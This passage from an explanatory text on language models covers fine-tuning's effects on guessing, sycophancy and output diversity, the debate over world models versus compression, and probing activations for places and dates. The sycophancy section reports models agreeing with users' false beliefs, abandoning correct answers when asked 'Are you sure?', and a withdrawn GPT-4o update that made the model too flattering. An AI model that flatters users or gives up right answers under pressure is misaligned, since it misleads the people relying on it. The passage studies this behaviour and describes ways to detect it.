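Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect. When the example responses always gave the true answer, the model answered unfamiliar questions with more and more falsehoods. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model learned to say this on new questions it couldn't answer. A third model saw the same number of "I don't know" responses, but they weren't matched to what the base model didn't know. It was equally likely to abstain on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

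Kang and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily learn each unfamiliar example separately, so it learns the single "blind guess" that gives the lowest loss over all of them, and falls back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar. In a multiple-choice experiment, they made B the right answer to half of the unfamiliar training questions and C the right answer to the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards an even split between B and C. This is the same effect as in the railway-year example, but here it can be measured. Even well-meaning writers of training examples can teach a model to guess, because they can't tell which facts the base model has stored.

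Fine-tuning can also make it harder to detect a guess from the model's probabilities. An early sign of this appeared in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the four answer options closely matched how often those options were correct, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts.

The most useful sign of a guess, for a reader, is a precise answer to an obscure question that changes when the question is asked again in a new conversation, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic version of this check on four leading models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed.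 The reported scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of questions, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%. The check removes about two thirds of the errors, but a developer judged on accuracy would reject it because it also reduces the number of right answers.

Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt also helps. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the scoring rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even with the rule in the prompt, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. "Answer only if you are at least 75% sure" is worth adding to a question, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer has a 75% chance of being right.

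### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when they are wrong. A small bias among raters is enough to produce it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model would correct it 60% of the time and agree 40% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons, the reward model learns to score that reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, optimal fine-tuning multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, so the fine-tuned model agrees 83% of the time.

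*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found such a bias in preference data. Responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, OpenAI's explanation is a diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled test, but it is what the formula would lead us to expect.

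*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that a reader can repeat. The researchers gave three fine-tuned models multiple-choice science questions twice, once without comment and once with a wrong suggestion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In one example, a model that had correctly chosen helium switched to hydrogen. The question and options were the same both times, so only the stated opinion could have caused the switch.

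The models could also abandon a right answer when asked "Are you sure?", which names no alternative and gives no reason. Attention heads move information between positions, and Chen and colleagues traced this switch to different heads from the ones that carry a stated opinion. We can't estimate from their study how common sycophancy is, because they kept only questions on which a model had switched. They also had no base models for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from fine-tuning. A base model might well agree with a stated opinion too, since people in web text often do.

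A model may be agreeing with the user if its answer follows the opinion in the prompt. To check, a user can ask the question in a new conversation without giving a view, then in another while giving the opposite view. If the model endorses both the original view and its opposite, neither endorsement is more than weak evidence. This test works best when the user's opinion carries no information about the answer, as with a science question. If a user corrects the model about the street they live on, it is sensible for the model to accept the correction, because the user is likely to know.

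Asking "Are you sure?" needs more care as a test, because a model that changes its answer may be correcting a real mistake rather than just agreeing. It is better to also ask it after a few questions whose answers are already known. If the model gives up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, it is responding to the pressure, and its revised answer to the question of interest deserves no extra trust.

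### Sameness

Fine-tuned models also tend to give the same answer again and again. This is a problem when someone wants a range of ideas or asks a question repeatedly to estimate the model's confidence, though it is harmless when a question has one right answer. It also makes "silicon sampling" unreliable, in which researchers give a model descriptions of different people and treat its replies as survey responses.

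Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the effect by stating a distribution in the prompt and asking a model for one draw from it, 200 times over. They compared the resulting frequencies with the target using total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model always says A, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If the target is an even split over five numbers and the model always gives the same number, the distance is 0.8. Because of chance, even a perfect sampler would typically score about 0.06 rather than zero on 200 draws from an even split over five options.

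Averaged over five targets, the distances were:

| Model family | Base | Fine-tuned | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The base models weren't good samplers either, and on a target of 70% and 30%, fine-tuning reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02. But the average distance increased in all three families, and a second run with a different random seed gave the same order. On the even split over five numbers, fine-tuned Qwen's distance reached 0.80, which is the distance for a model that always gives the same number.

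More training of any kind could have caused this, so Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which was built from the same base model with trillions more tokens of ordinary next-token training. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance rose at every stage of fine-tuning: 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on automatic checks. Each stage built on the one before, so we can't tell from these figures how much harm DPO would do alone. But SFT evidently does some harm, and Mistral had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to its public description.

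In another test, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and added only a fraction of the weight changes from fine-tuning to the base model. The distance grew as they increased the fraction, and it grew further when they made the changes 25% larger than those from fine-tuning. Together with the Coder result, this is good evidence that fine-tuning causes the loss of sampling ability, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

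The SFT loss by itself should preserve variety, because its optimum matches the frequencies in the data. Answers probably become more alike because most prompts in a fine-tuning set come with only one response, so the model is rarely trained on several acceptable answers to the same prompt. Rewarding each response separately then makes it optimal to repeat the best one.

Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token, doesn't help much. In GPT-4o, the top two options differed by more than 14 units of log-probability on some targets. A 70/30 split would require shrinking that difference to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which takes a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

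Yet the model still has information about the distribution. When asked to describe the 70/30 target instead of drawing from it, GPT-4o gave 0.70 and 0.30, and across five tasks its descriptions were only 0.03 away from the targets. The same held for real opinions. Jang and his co-authors asked GPT-4o 100 questions from American surveys, answering as 100 different people. They repeated some of these pairs of person and question 50 times, and for 57% of them the model gave the same answer every time. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the survey results, while a single request for the whole distribution came within 0.22. A single answer from a fine-tuned model can thus be a poor guide to what the model can report about the alternatives.

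Repeating a question that has many acceptable answers can reveal sameness. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o said 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it said 37 in 52% of calls. Changing the wording or the order of the options reveals more than repeating the same prompt. In the survey experiment, these changes spread out the answers and cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36, whereas changes in spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The check for guessing should also use reworded questions, because a model can consistently repeat an invented date.

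### Changing the objective

All these checks work on a finished model. A developer can also change what the model learns from, as Kang and colleagues did when they scored abstaining higher than a wrong answer.

 

For long responses, a developer needs a reward model to judge the facts, but reward models also guess when a claim is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained some reward models on data in which every unfamiliar claim was true, and these models learned to give unfamiliar claims a high reward in general. Fine-tuning a language model against such a reward model would teach it to make up facts. Kang and colleagues therefore trained "conservative" reward models that avoid overestimating unfamiliar claims. Fine-tuning with these produced factual biographies and plot summaries of books and films more reliably than SFT or reinforcement learning with a standard reward model.

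To reduce sameness, Klypa and Cherednichenko propose replacing the SFT loss with one called TOFU, which combines two older ideas. The first computes the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the model gives the example token 0.8 and one alternative 0.2, squaring and rescaling turns the 0.8 into 0.94. Training then pushes the token up with a strength of 0.06 instead of 0.20, which leaves more probability on the alternative. The second, focal loss, shifts training from tokens the model already predicts well to those it doesn't. At a common setting, a token with probability 0.9 gets about 3% of its usual push, and one with probability 0.1 gets about 122%. Klypa and Cherednichenko report that TOFU made outputs more diverse across several models and benchmarks while keeping quality high.

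Jang and his co-authors suggest going further by rewarding groups of responses instead of single ones, so that repeating one good answer would no longer be optimal, but they haven't tested this.

Focal loss, a remedy for sameness, could make guessing worse. It pushes harder on many low-probability tokens, such as the year of the small town's railway station, which may teach a model to state facts it hasn't stored. Klypa and Cherednichenko checked factual knowledge, but with multiple-choice tests, which don't show whether a model would have abstained.

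## Deciding what counts as a world model and what counts as compression

A model could admit ignorance at exactly the right moments without having a world model. Researchers looking at the same experiment often disagree about whether a network has one, because they mean different things by the term. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 suggestion that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Some researchers today require only that a network represent the world, while others follow Craik and also require that it be able to try out alternatives on that representation.

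### What the sceptics claim

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts replying in place of one of the people. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus has no useful reply because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

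This argument is about meaning, and a system might represent a domain's structure without meaning anything by its words. The argument also depends on how much the octopus has overheard. A language model's training text contains a great deal about bears, far more than the little in two people's messages. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that some theories of reference don't require direct contact. On Saul Kripke's theory, people can refer to someone they have never met because their use of the name goes back, through other speakers, to that person.

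Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the costs and biases of large training sets. They used it to describe a system that stitches together pieces of language it has observed, using information about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers supply the coherence.

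The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different comparison in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He began with a German construction firm that copied a floor plan in 2013 and found three rooms of different sizes all labelled 14.13 square metres. To save memory, the photocopier had stored one image for several patches that looked alike, so the copy was legible but wrong. Chiang argued that ChatGPT likewise keeps an approximation of the web's text and fills the gaps with fluent sentences, which makes its errors hard to spot.

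The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires more structure in a world model. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. In an ordinary chess program, a programmer can point to the data structure that holds the board. Nobody can do this in a language model, and Marcus thinks this lack affects how language models play chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also made illegal moves.

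Those examples are from the first half of 2025. An illegal move shows that the model didn't reliably use a correct board at that point in the game, but it may still have had a partial or unreliable one. Marcus's assessment has since changed somewhat. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99% with different supporting software. The puzzles' organisers reported that it kept compact notes on the state of each puzzle, such as which way a hub was facing and how long each mechanism was. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the system creates and manipulates symbolic world models, and says the key question is how robust this ability is. These notes are good evidence about the whole system, but because they are text that the model writes and then reads back, they don't show what its activations represent.

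Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and now runs AMI Labs, mainly objects that language models can't predict the outcomes of their actions. At Brown University (2026), he said this was true of almost all of today's "agentic" systems. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that he repeated the point in October and said that language models don't reliably understand physical laws. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he accepts that they handle sequences of symbols well but argues that a child learns more about the world from watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him describing a world model as a mental model of how the world works "so that you can manipulate in your mind".

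So evidence against one sceptic's view may be irrelevant to another's. A network that tracked every piece on a chessboard would contradict Marcus's 2025 account, but tracking the pieces wouldn't enable it to predict the results of its moves, as LeCun requires. Bender and Koller could still deny that the network means anything by "queen".

### The argument that good prediction requires a model

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning a world model, because "This text is actually a projection of the world." Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). In a 2023 conversation, Sutskever illustrated the idea with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the network must predict the name. Predicting it well requires keeping track of the clues, the suspects and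 their motives.

The first step of the argument is that text depends on the situations and people that produced it, so information about them helps to predict it. The second is that a network trained hard enough to predict text will therefore come to represent them. The first step is hard to deny, but the second is weaker because a network can get most of the benefit from simpler methods. In a typical detective novel, the murderer is a character the reader has met several times and not the most obvious suspect, so a rule of thumb based on that pattern would beat random guessing without following any clues. Hong's proof that the best predictor needs different activations for texts with different continuations only partly supports Sutskever, because it doesn't show that those activations are organised like the situation in the story.

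Millière and Buckner also reject the inference from "training minimised next-token error" to "the model only predicts tokens", which they call the "redescription fallacy". The training objective doesn't settle how the trained network works, so it can't establish whether the network has a world model. They think small networks trained on board games plausibly meet a minimal definition of a world model, but consider the case for real language models more controversial.

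Mitchell was more doubtful. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she concluded that there was not yet strong evidence that language models have abstract world models, although she and colleagues had tried and failed to refute one of the main board-game results. She also suggested a more useful approach, specifying what questions a given world model should be able to answer, how much work it takes to extract the answers, and how far the model should generalize to new situations.

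### Why prediction is compression

Both camps appeal to compression. Sutskever calls what the network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation", while Chiang uses compression to mean that most of the original is gone. A method called arithmetic coding gives an exact connection between compression and prediction.

Take the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The token that actually comes next picks out one part. Divide that part in the same way for the following token, and so on. Suppose a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", then gives "the" 0.9 and "fish" 0.8. The three tokens narrow the interval to a width of 0.44 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.317. To transmit the text, a sender only needs to name a number inside the final interval, and the narrower the interval is, the more binary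 digits this takes. Apart from a small fixed overhead, the cost is −log₂ of the width. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, each token contributes

cost = −log₂ p(token) bits

Here the three tokens take 1.18, 0.15 and 0.32 bits, or 1.66 in total. Without a model, and with 50,000 equally likely tokens to choose from, the same three would take about 47 bits. A receiver with the same model can divide the interval in the same way and recover the text exactly. The total number of bits is the cross-entropy loss, so lowering the loss shortens the message.

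Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) made this equivalence widely known among AI researchers with *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, as the predictor in an arithmetic coder. It compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images, and 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. But these figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than the roughly one gigabyte of data in each test. The experiment also doesn't show that Chinchilla had learned about images from text, because a good general predictor can pick up regularities from earlier in the same file.

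This kind of compression is lossless, but Chiang was describing the weights alone, from which the training text can't be rebuilt exactly. The activations are a third thing that can be compressed. For each input, they may keep only some of the information in the text.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured this last kind of compression. They estimated how much information a model's activations carry about the input, I(X;Z), and about the text that follows, I(Y;Z), where X is the input, Y the following text and Z the activations. An efficient representation keeps only what helps with prediction, so they used the ratio

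optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

and treated 1 as the ideal. In the version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, information about the following text first rose. Then, as the loss levelled off, the model slowly shed information about the input, and the ratio moved towards 1. The version with 1 billion weights went through the first phase but not the second. Across 47 models whose weights are public, a higher ratio went with better scores on six benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52), while information about the following text had almost no correlation with the scores by itself (0.08).

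Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models learn an optimal compression of their training data, but "optimal" has a narrow meaning here. Most of the figures concern single tokens, and none goes back more than four tokens, because longer sequences are too rare to yield reliable estimates. The ideal ratio of 1 is also a simplified limit, and the true limit can be stricter. A model that tracked where everyone was in a story could get the same ratio as one that relied on thousands of local word patterns, so the study supports describing training as lossy compression but doesn't show what the compressed form contains. In two model families, fine-tuning could increase the information about which responses people prefer while barely changing the total information about the input. Conklin and colleagues suggest that base training does the broad compression and that fine-tuning edits the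 result.

### What compression does with addition

Compression and a world model can both describe the same language model, though people often present them as rivals. Addition is a good example. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table of the sums of every pair has 900 × 900, or 810,000, entries. Each sum lies between 200 and 1,998 and takes 11 bits to store, so the table takes up about 1.1 megabytes. The rule for adding in columns and carrying takes a few lines of code. That rule is the shortest description of the table, and anyone who has it can also add numbers that aren't in the table.

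Chiang made the same point in his essay, writing that the best way to compress a file with a million worked sums would be to derive the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He complained that GPT-3 hadn't done this, since it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 10% of five-digit problems right. Current models do much better. So Chiang and Sutskever agree about what ideal compression would produce but disagree about how close real networks have come to it.

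Many other ways to get sums right fall between the table and the rule. Suppose a network carries into the next column only when the two digits in the current column add up to at least 10, without counting any carried 1. For 245 + 357, the units give 12, so it carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to only 9, so it doesn't carry again, although with the carried 1 they make 10. Its answer is 502 instead of 602. This shortcut fails only when one carry causes another, so it gets 737,550 of the 810,000 sums right, or 91%. On random test questions, its mistakes could look like occasional slips in applying the full rule. On ten-digit numbers, it would be right only about 65% of the time, while the full rule would still be right every time.

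Whether training replaces such a shortcut with the rule depends partly on what the loss measures, which is prediction error and not the size of the weights. A model with 7 billion weights has room for the 1.1-megabyte table more than ten thousand times over, so lack of space won't make it learn the rule. But a model that memorises can only store sums it has seen. If nearly every sum in the training text is new, its loss is about 11 bits on each new sum, while a model that has learned the rule has almost no loss. Varied data therefore favours the rule, even in a very large network. The effect may still be weak, because sums are a tiny part of web text and correcting the last 9% of them would hardly change the average loss.

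Experiments have produced both outcomes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on other pairs. Much later in training it began to get the other pairs right too, and the researchers found that it was representing numbers as angles and adding them by combining rotations. Its training loss was already very low before this change, so the researchers could not have told from that loss alone whether it had memorised a table or learned the rule. The training also penalised large weights, which ordinary cross-entropy does not do, and this penalty helped to remove the memorised solution. By contrast, Mitchell cites papers that found that larger language models probably rely on collections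 of heuristics for their imperfect arithmetic.

Mitchell describes a classic example of a heuristic, learned by an image classifier that was supposed to recognise malignant skin lesions. It had also learned to treat a ruler in the photo as a sign of cancer, because dermatologists had more often photographed malignant lesions next to one. The rule worked on the training photos but had nothing to do with skin. Most cases are less clear-cut. Column addition itself uses a small look-up table, the hundred sums of two single digits, plus a rule for carrying. It is more than a patchwork because these few parts combine to handle numbers of any length. So the difference is partly one of degree, and a network can have both. Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture too, and that our limited memory and energy push us towards more general models.

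### Definitions that an experiment can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer the most precise definition of a represented state. Consider again a story about a key that may be in a drawer or a coat. Call the situation W and the text X, with a function α that turns the situation into text. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the text into activations Z, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output Y. The network contains a world model M, here the location of the key, if there is a simple readout g such that

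φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where φ₁ takes the situation directly to the key's location. In words, reading the location from the activations gives the same result as looking in the room. In practice a good approximation is enough. The readout must be simple, often just a weighted sum of the activations, because a powerful one could work out the location from the text by itself and take credit that belongs to the network.

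Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if an equally simple readout can't get the same information from the input. For example, finding the key's location in the activations proves little if the story always mentions it in the last sentence. The network has to work out where the key is if someone swaps the contents of the drawer and the coat halfway through. A world model is "emergent" if an equally simple readout can't get the information from the output either, which excludes a network whose task is to name the location.

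Neither condition guarantees that the network uses the information. For that, they require the model to be "causal":

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

Here h picks out some aspect of the output, such as where a character goes to look for the key, and φ₂ predicts that aspect from M alone. Their example is a network trained on Amazon reviews. One unit's activation reflected whether a review was positive. Fixing the unit at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made it write positive text, but the unit determined only the tone. They call M "causally complete" if it determines the entire output, which they think may be possible for networks like the one that learned modular addition but unlikely for ChatGPT. For general-purpose models they expect at most "local" world models, which work in some contexts and not in others.

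Under this definition, whether a network has a world model depends on how it works internally. A program could use a look-up table to predict every position in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wouldn't say that it had a model of the game. They allow a network to combine a world model with heuristics, as they believe happens in a network trained on the board game Othello. They deliberately leave actions out of their definition, so a network could meet it and still fail LeCun's.

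Under a related standard, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, internal states represent a domain if the relations among the states mirror relations in the domain and the system's success depends on this match. A network whose activations for nearby lakes were close together might qualify as having a map if it used those distances, for example to judge which lake is nearer to a town, but a network that only stored each lake's area separately would not. The requirement that success depend on the match is essential because with enough activations one can find some pattern that matches almost anything. Iwan Williams (2025) sees a further difficulty in applying this account to language models. Because their task is to produce text, one has to show that their success depends on a match with the world and not only with regularities in language.

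Millière and Buckner also require that a representation can be wrong, which suggests a test. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the activations encode "plural", and changing them to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. If the activations already encode "singular", the error arose somewhere else. The same reasoning applies when a model gives a false answer after fine-tuning.

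Fine-tuning may affect whether activations count as representing the world. Millière and Buckner describe Mollo and Millière's argument that next-token training selects internal states for predicting text, while training on human preferences also selects them for factual accuracy, which depends on the world. But the argument is much weaker for claims that raters can't check.

Another family of definitions is based on states. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. In a building with three floors, a lift that starts at the bottom and goes up twice and down once is in the same state as one that has gone up once, because either can now go up or down. A lift that has gone up twice is in a different state, because it can't go up again. A model trained on sequences of lift movements should allow the same next moves in the first two cases and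 different ones in the third. A researcher can test this from the outputs alone, and formal sequence tests do so systematically. The disadvantage is that a large enough look-up table would also pass.

LeCun's standard is stricter in a different way. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually define a world model as something that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, also distinguishes understanding the world from predicting its future. Mitchell illustrates the differences with a scale of solar system models from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where they will be next month. Only a simulator based on gravity can predict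 what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell placed word associations near the map and the tracking of characters in a story near the orrery. At the time, she knew of little evidence for detailed simulators in language models.

The table matches these definitions with the tests that bear on them.

| A world model is … | Tests that bear on it | What could still mislead |
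|---|---|---|
| a state that one can read from the activations and that affects the output (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg) | Decoding, compared with the same readout from the input; intervention | The state may affect only part of the output |
| a set of internal relations that mirror the domain and explain success (Shea, Williams) | Decoding of relations such as distances; intervention on them | The match may be with patterns in language |
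| a consistent treatment of histories that lead to the same state | Sequence tests | A large look-up table would pass |
| a means of predicting what actions or changes would do (LeCun) | Transfer to changed conditions; questions about hypothetical changes | The new cases may resemble the training data |

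## Reading facts about the world from a model's activations

A probe can serve as the simple readout in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model. A probe can predict roughly where a place is from the activations its name produces. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether this means language models contain a map.

### How to build and score a probe

A researcher first chooses a property, such as latitude and longitude, and collects items for which the true values are known. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through Meta's Llama-2 base models and saved the activations at the last token of each name, in every layer. In the version with 7 billion weights, that gives 4,096 numbers per name and layer. A linear probe predicts latitude as one weighted sum of these numbers and longitude as another. Ridge regression,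 the method they used, finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A has one row of activations for each place, and Y holds the true coordinates. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then scores the probe on places not used to fit it.

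The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. Oslo, Madrid, Mexico City and Quito lie at about 60, 40, 20 and 0 degrees north, so their average is 30 and the squared distances from it add up to 2,000. If a probe predicts 50, 40, 30 and 10, its squared errors add up to 300, and R² is 1 − 300/2,000, or 0.85. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative number.

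R² can make errors look smaller than they are. The typical error, as a fraction of the overall spread, is √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.59 leaves an error of 64% of the spread, and an R² of 0.87 leaves 36%.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much more a flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can learn by itself than a linear probe can. They used ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so even simple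 probes need controls.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that a more flexible probe predicted the locations of places only slightly better than a linear one. On the largest Llama-2 model, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.911, and a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units reached 0.926.

### A map in Llama-2

For the 7-billion-weight model, Gurnee and Tegmark report an R² of 0.88 for the locations of places around the world and 0.79 for the years in which historical figures died. Accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe less accurate. For places in New York City, many of which are obscure, even the 70-billion-weight model reached only 0.36.

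"Language Models Represent Space and Time" calls representations of space and time "basic ingredients" of a world model, but notes that they don't amount to a dynamic causal model alone. It also explains how its own probe could mislead. Suppose the activations contain only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe can weight each feature by the coordinates of the country's centre, such as a latitude of 46 for France and 0 for Kenya, which puts every place at the centre of its country. The resulting map would look good, but its geometry would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

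To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has some geometry of its own, but pointed out that yes-or-no features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

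### The same map from word associations

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from which words occur near it. If a probe can also recover the locations of places from these vectors, its success on a language model doesn't show that the model has done more than store word associations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. He averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages.

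Averaged word vectors from three standard sets gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. His own probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published figures. The language model did considerably better, but the averaged word vectors still accounted for at least half of the variation in location.

Names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. A weighted sum of many such associations gives a rough longitude, though none of these words specifies one.

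Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why the clues add up to a map. Let P(i) be how often word i occurs, and P(i, j) how often words i and j occur near each other. Word embeddings approximately arrange their vectors so that the dot product of two of them equals

ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

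which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that for place names this quantity depends only on the distance between the places. The dot products then depend only on distance too, which forces the vectors into a regular shape. Their main directions of variation are slow waves across the map, followed by faster and weaker ones, and a linear probe can approximate latitude by adding up waves. For the months of the year, the two slowest waves are a sine and a cosine, so the months form a circle. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in the activations of large language models.

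They also removed every co-occurrence between different months from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry information about the season, so the months' co-occurrences with other words were enough to put them in order.

The associations contain real geography because people write about nearby places together, which makes superficial statistics harder to separate from knowledge of the world. A static embedding holds information about where places are, though nothing in it computes with that information. The reanalysis makes a successful probe weaker evidence that a model goes beyond associations, but the decoded locations are still real.

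Averaged word vectors also don't indicate which Springfield or which Henry a name refers to, so Barenholtz tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec. It gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table compares these entity vectors with the alternatives, using only the places and people that have an entity vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model than Llama-2-7B.

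| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

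The entity vectors and Llama-2-7B are statistically indistinguishable at predicting year of death. For places, the entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² squares the errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can cancel out good precision everywhere else. Llama-2's median error is about the distance from London to Geneva, while the entity vectors' is about the distance from London to Athens. These results suggest that fixed associations can produce a rough map of the world, and that the language models have a more precise one.

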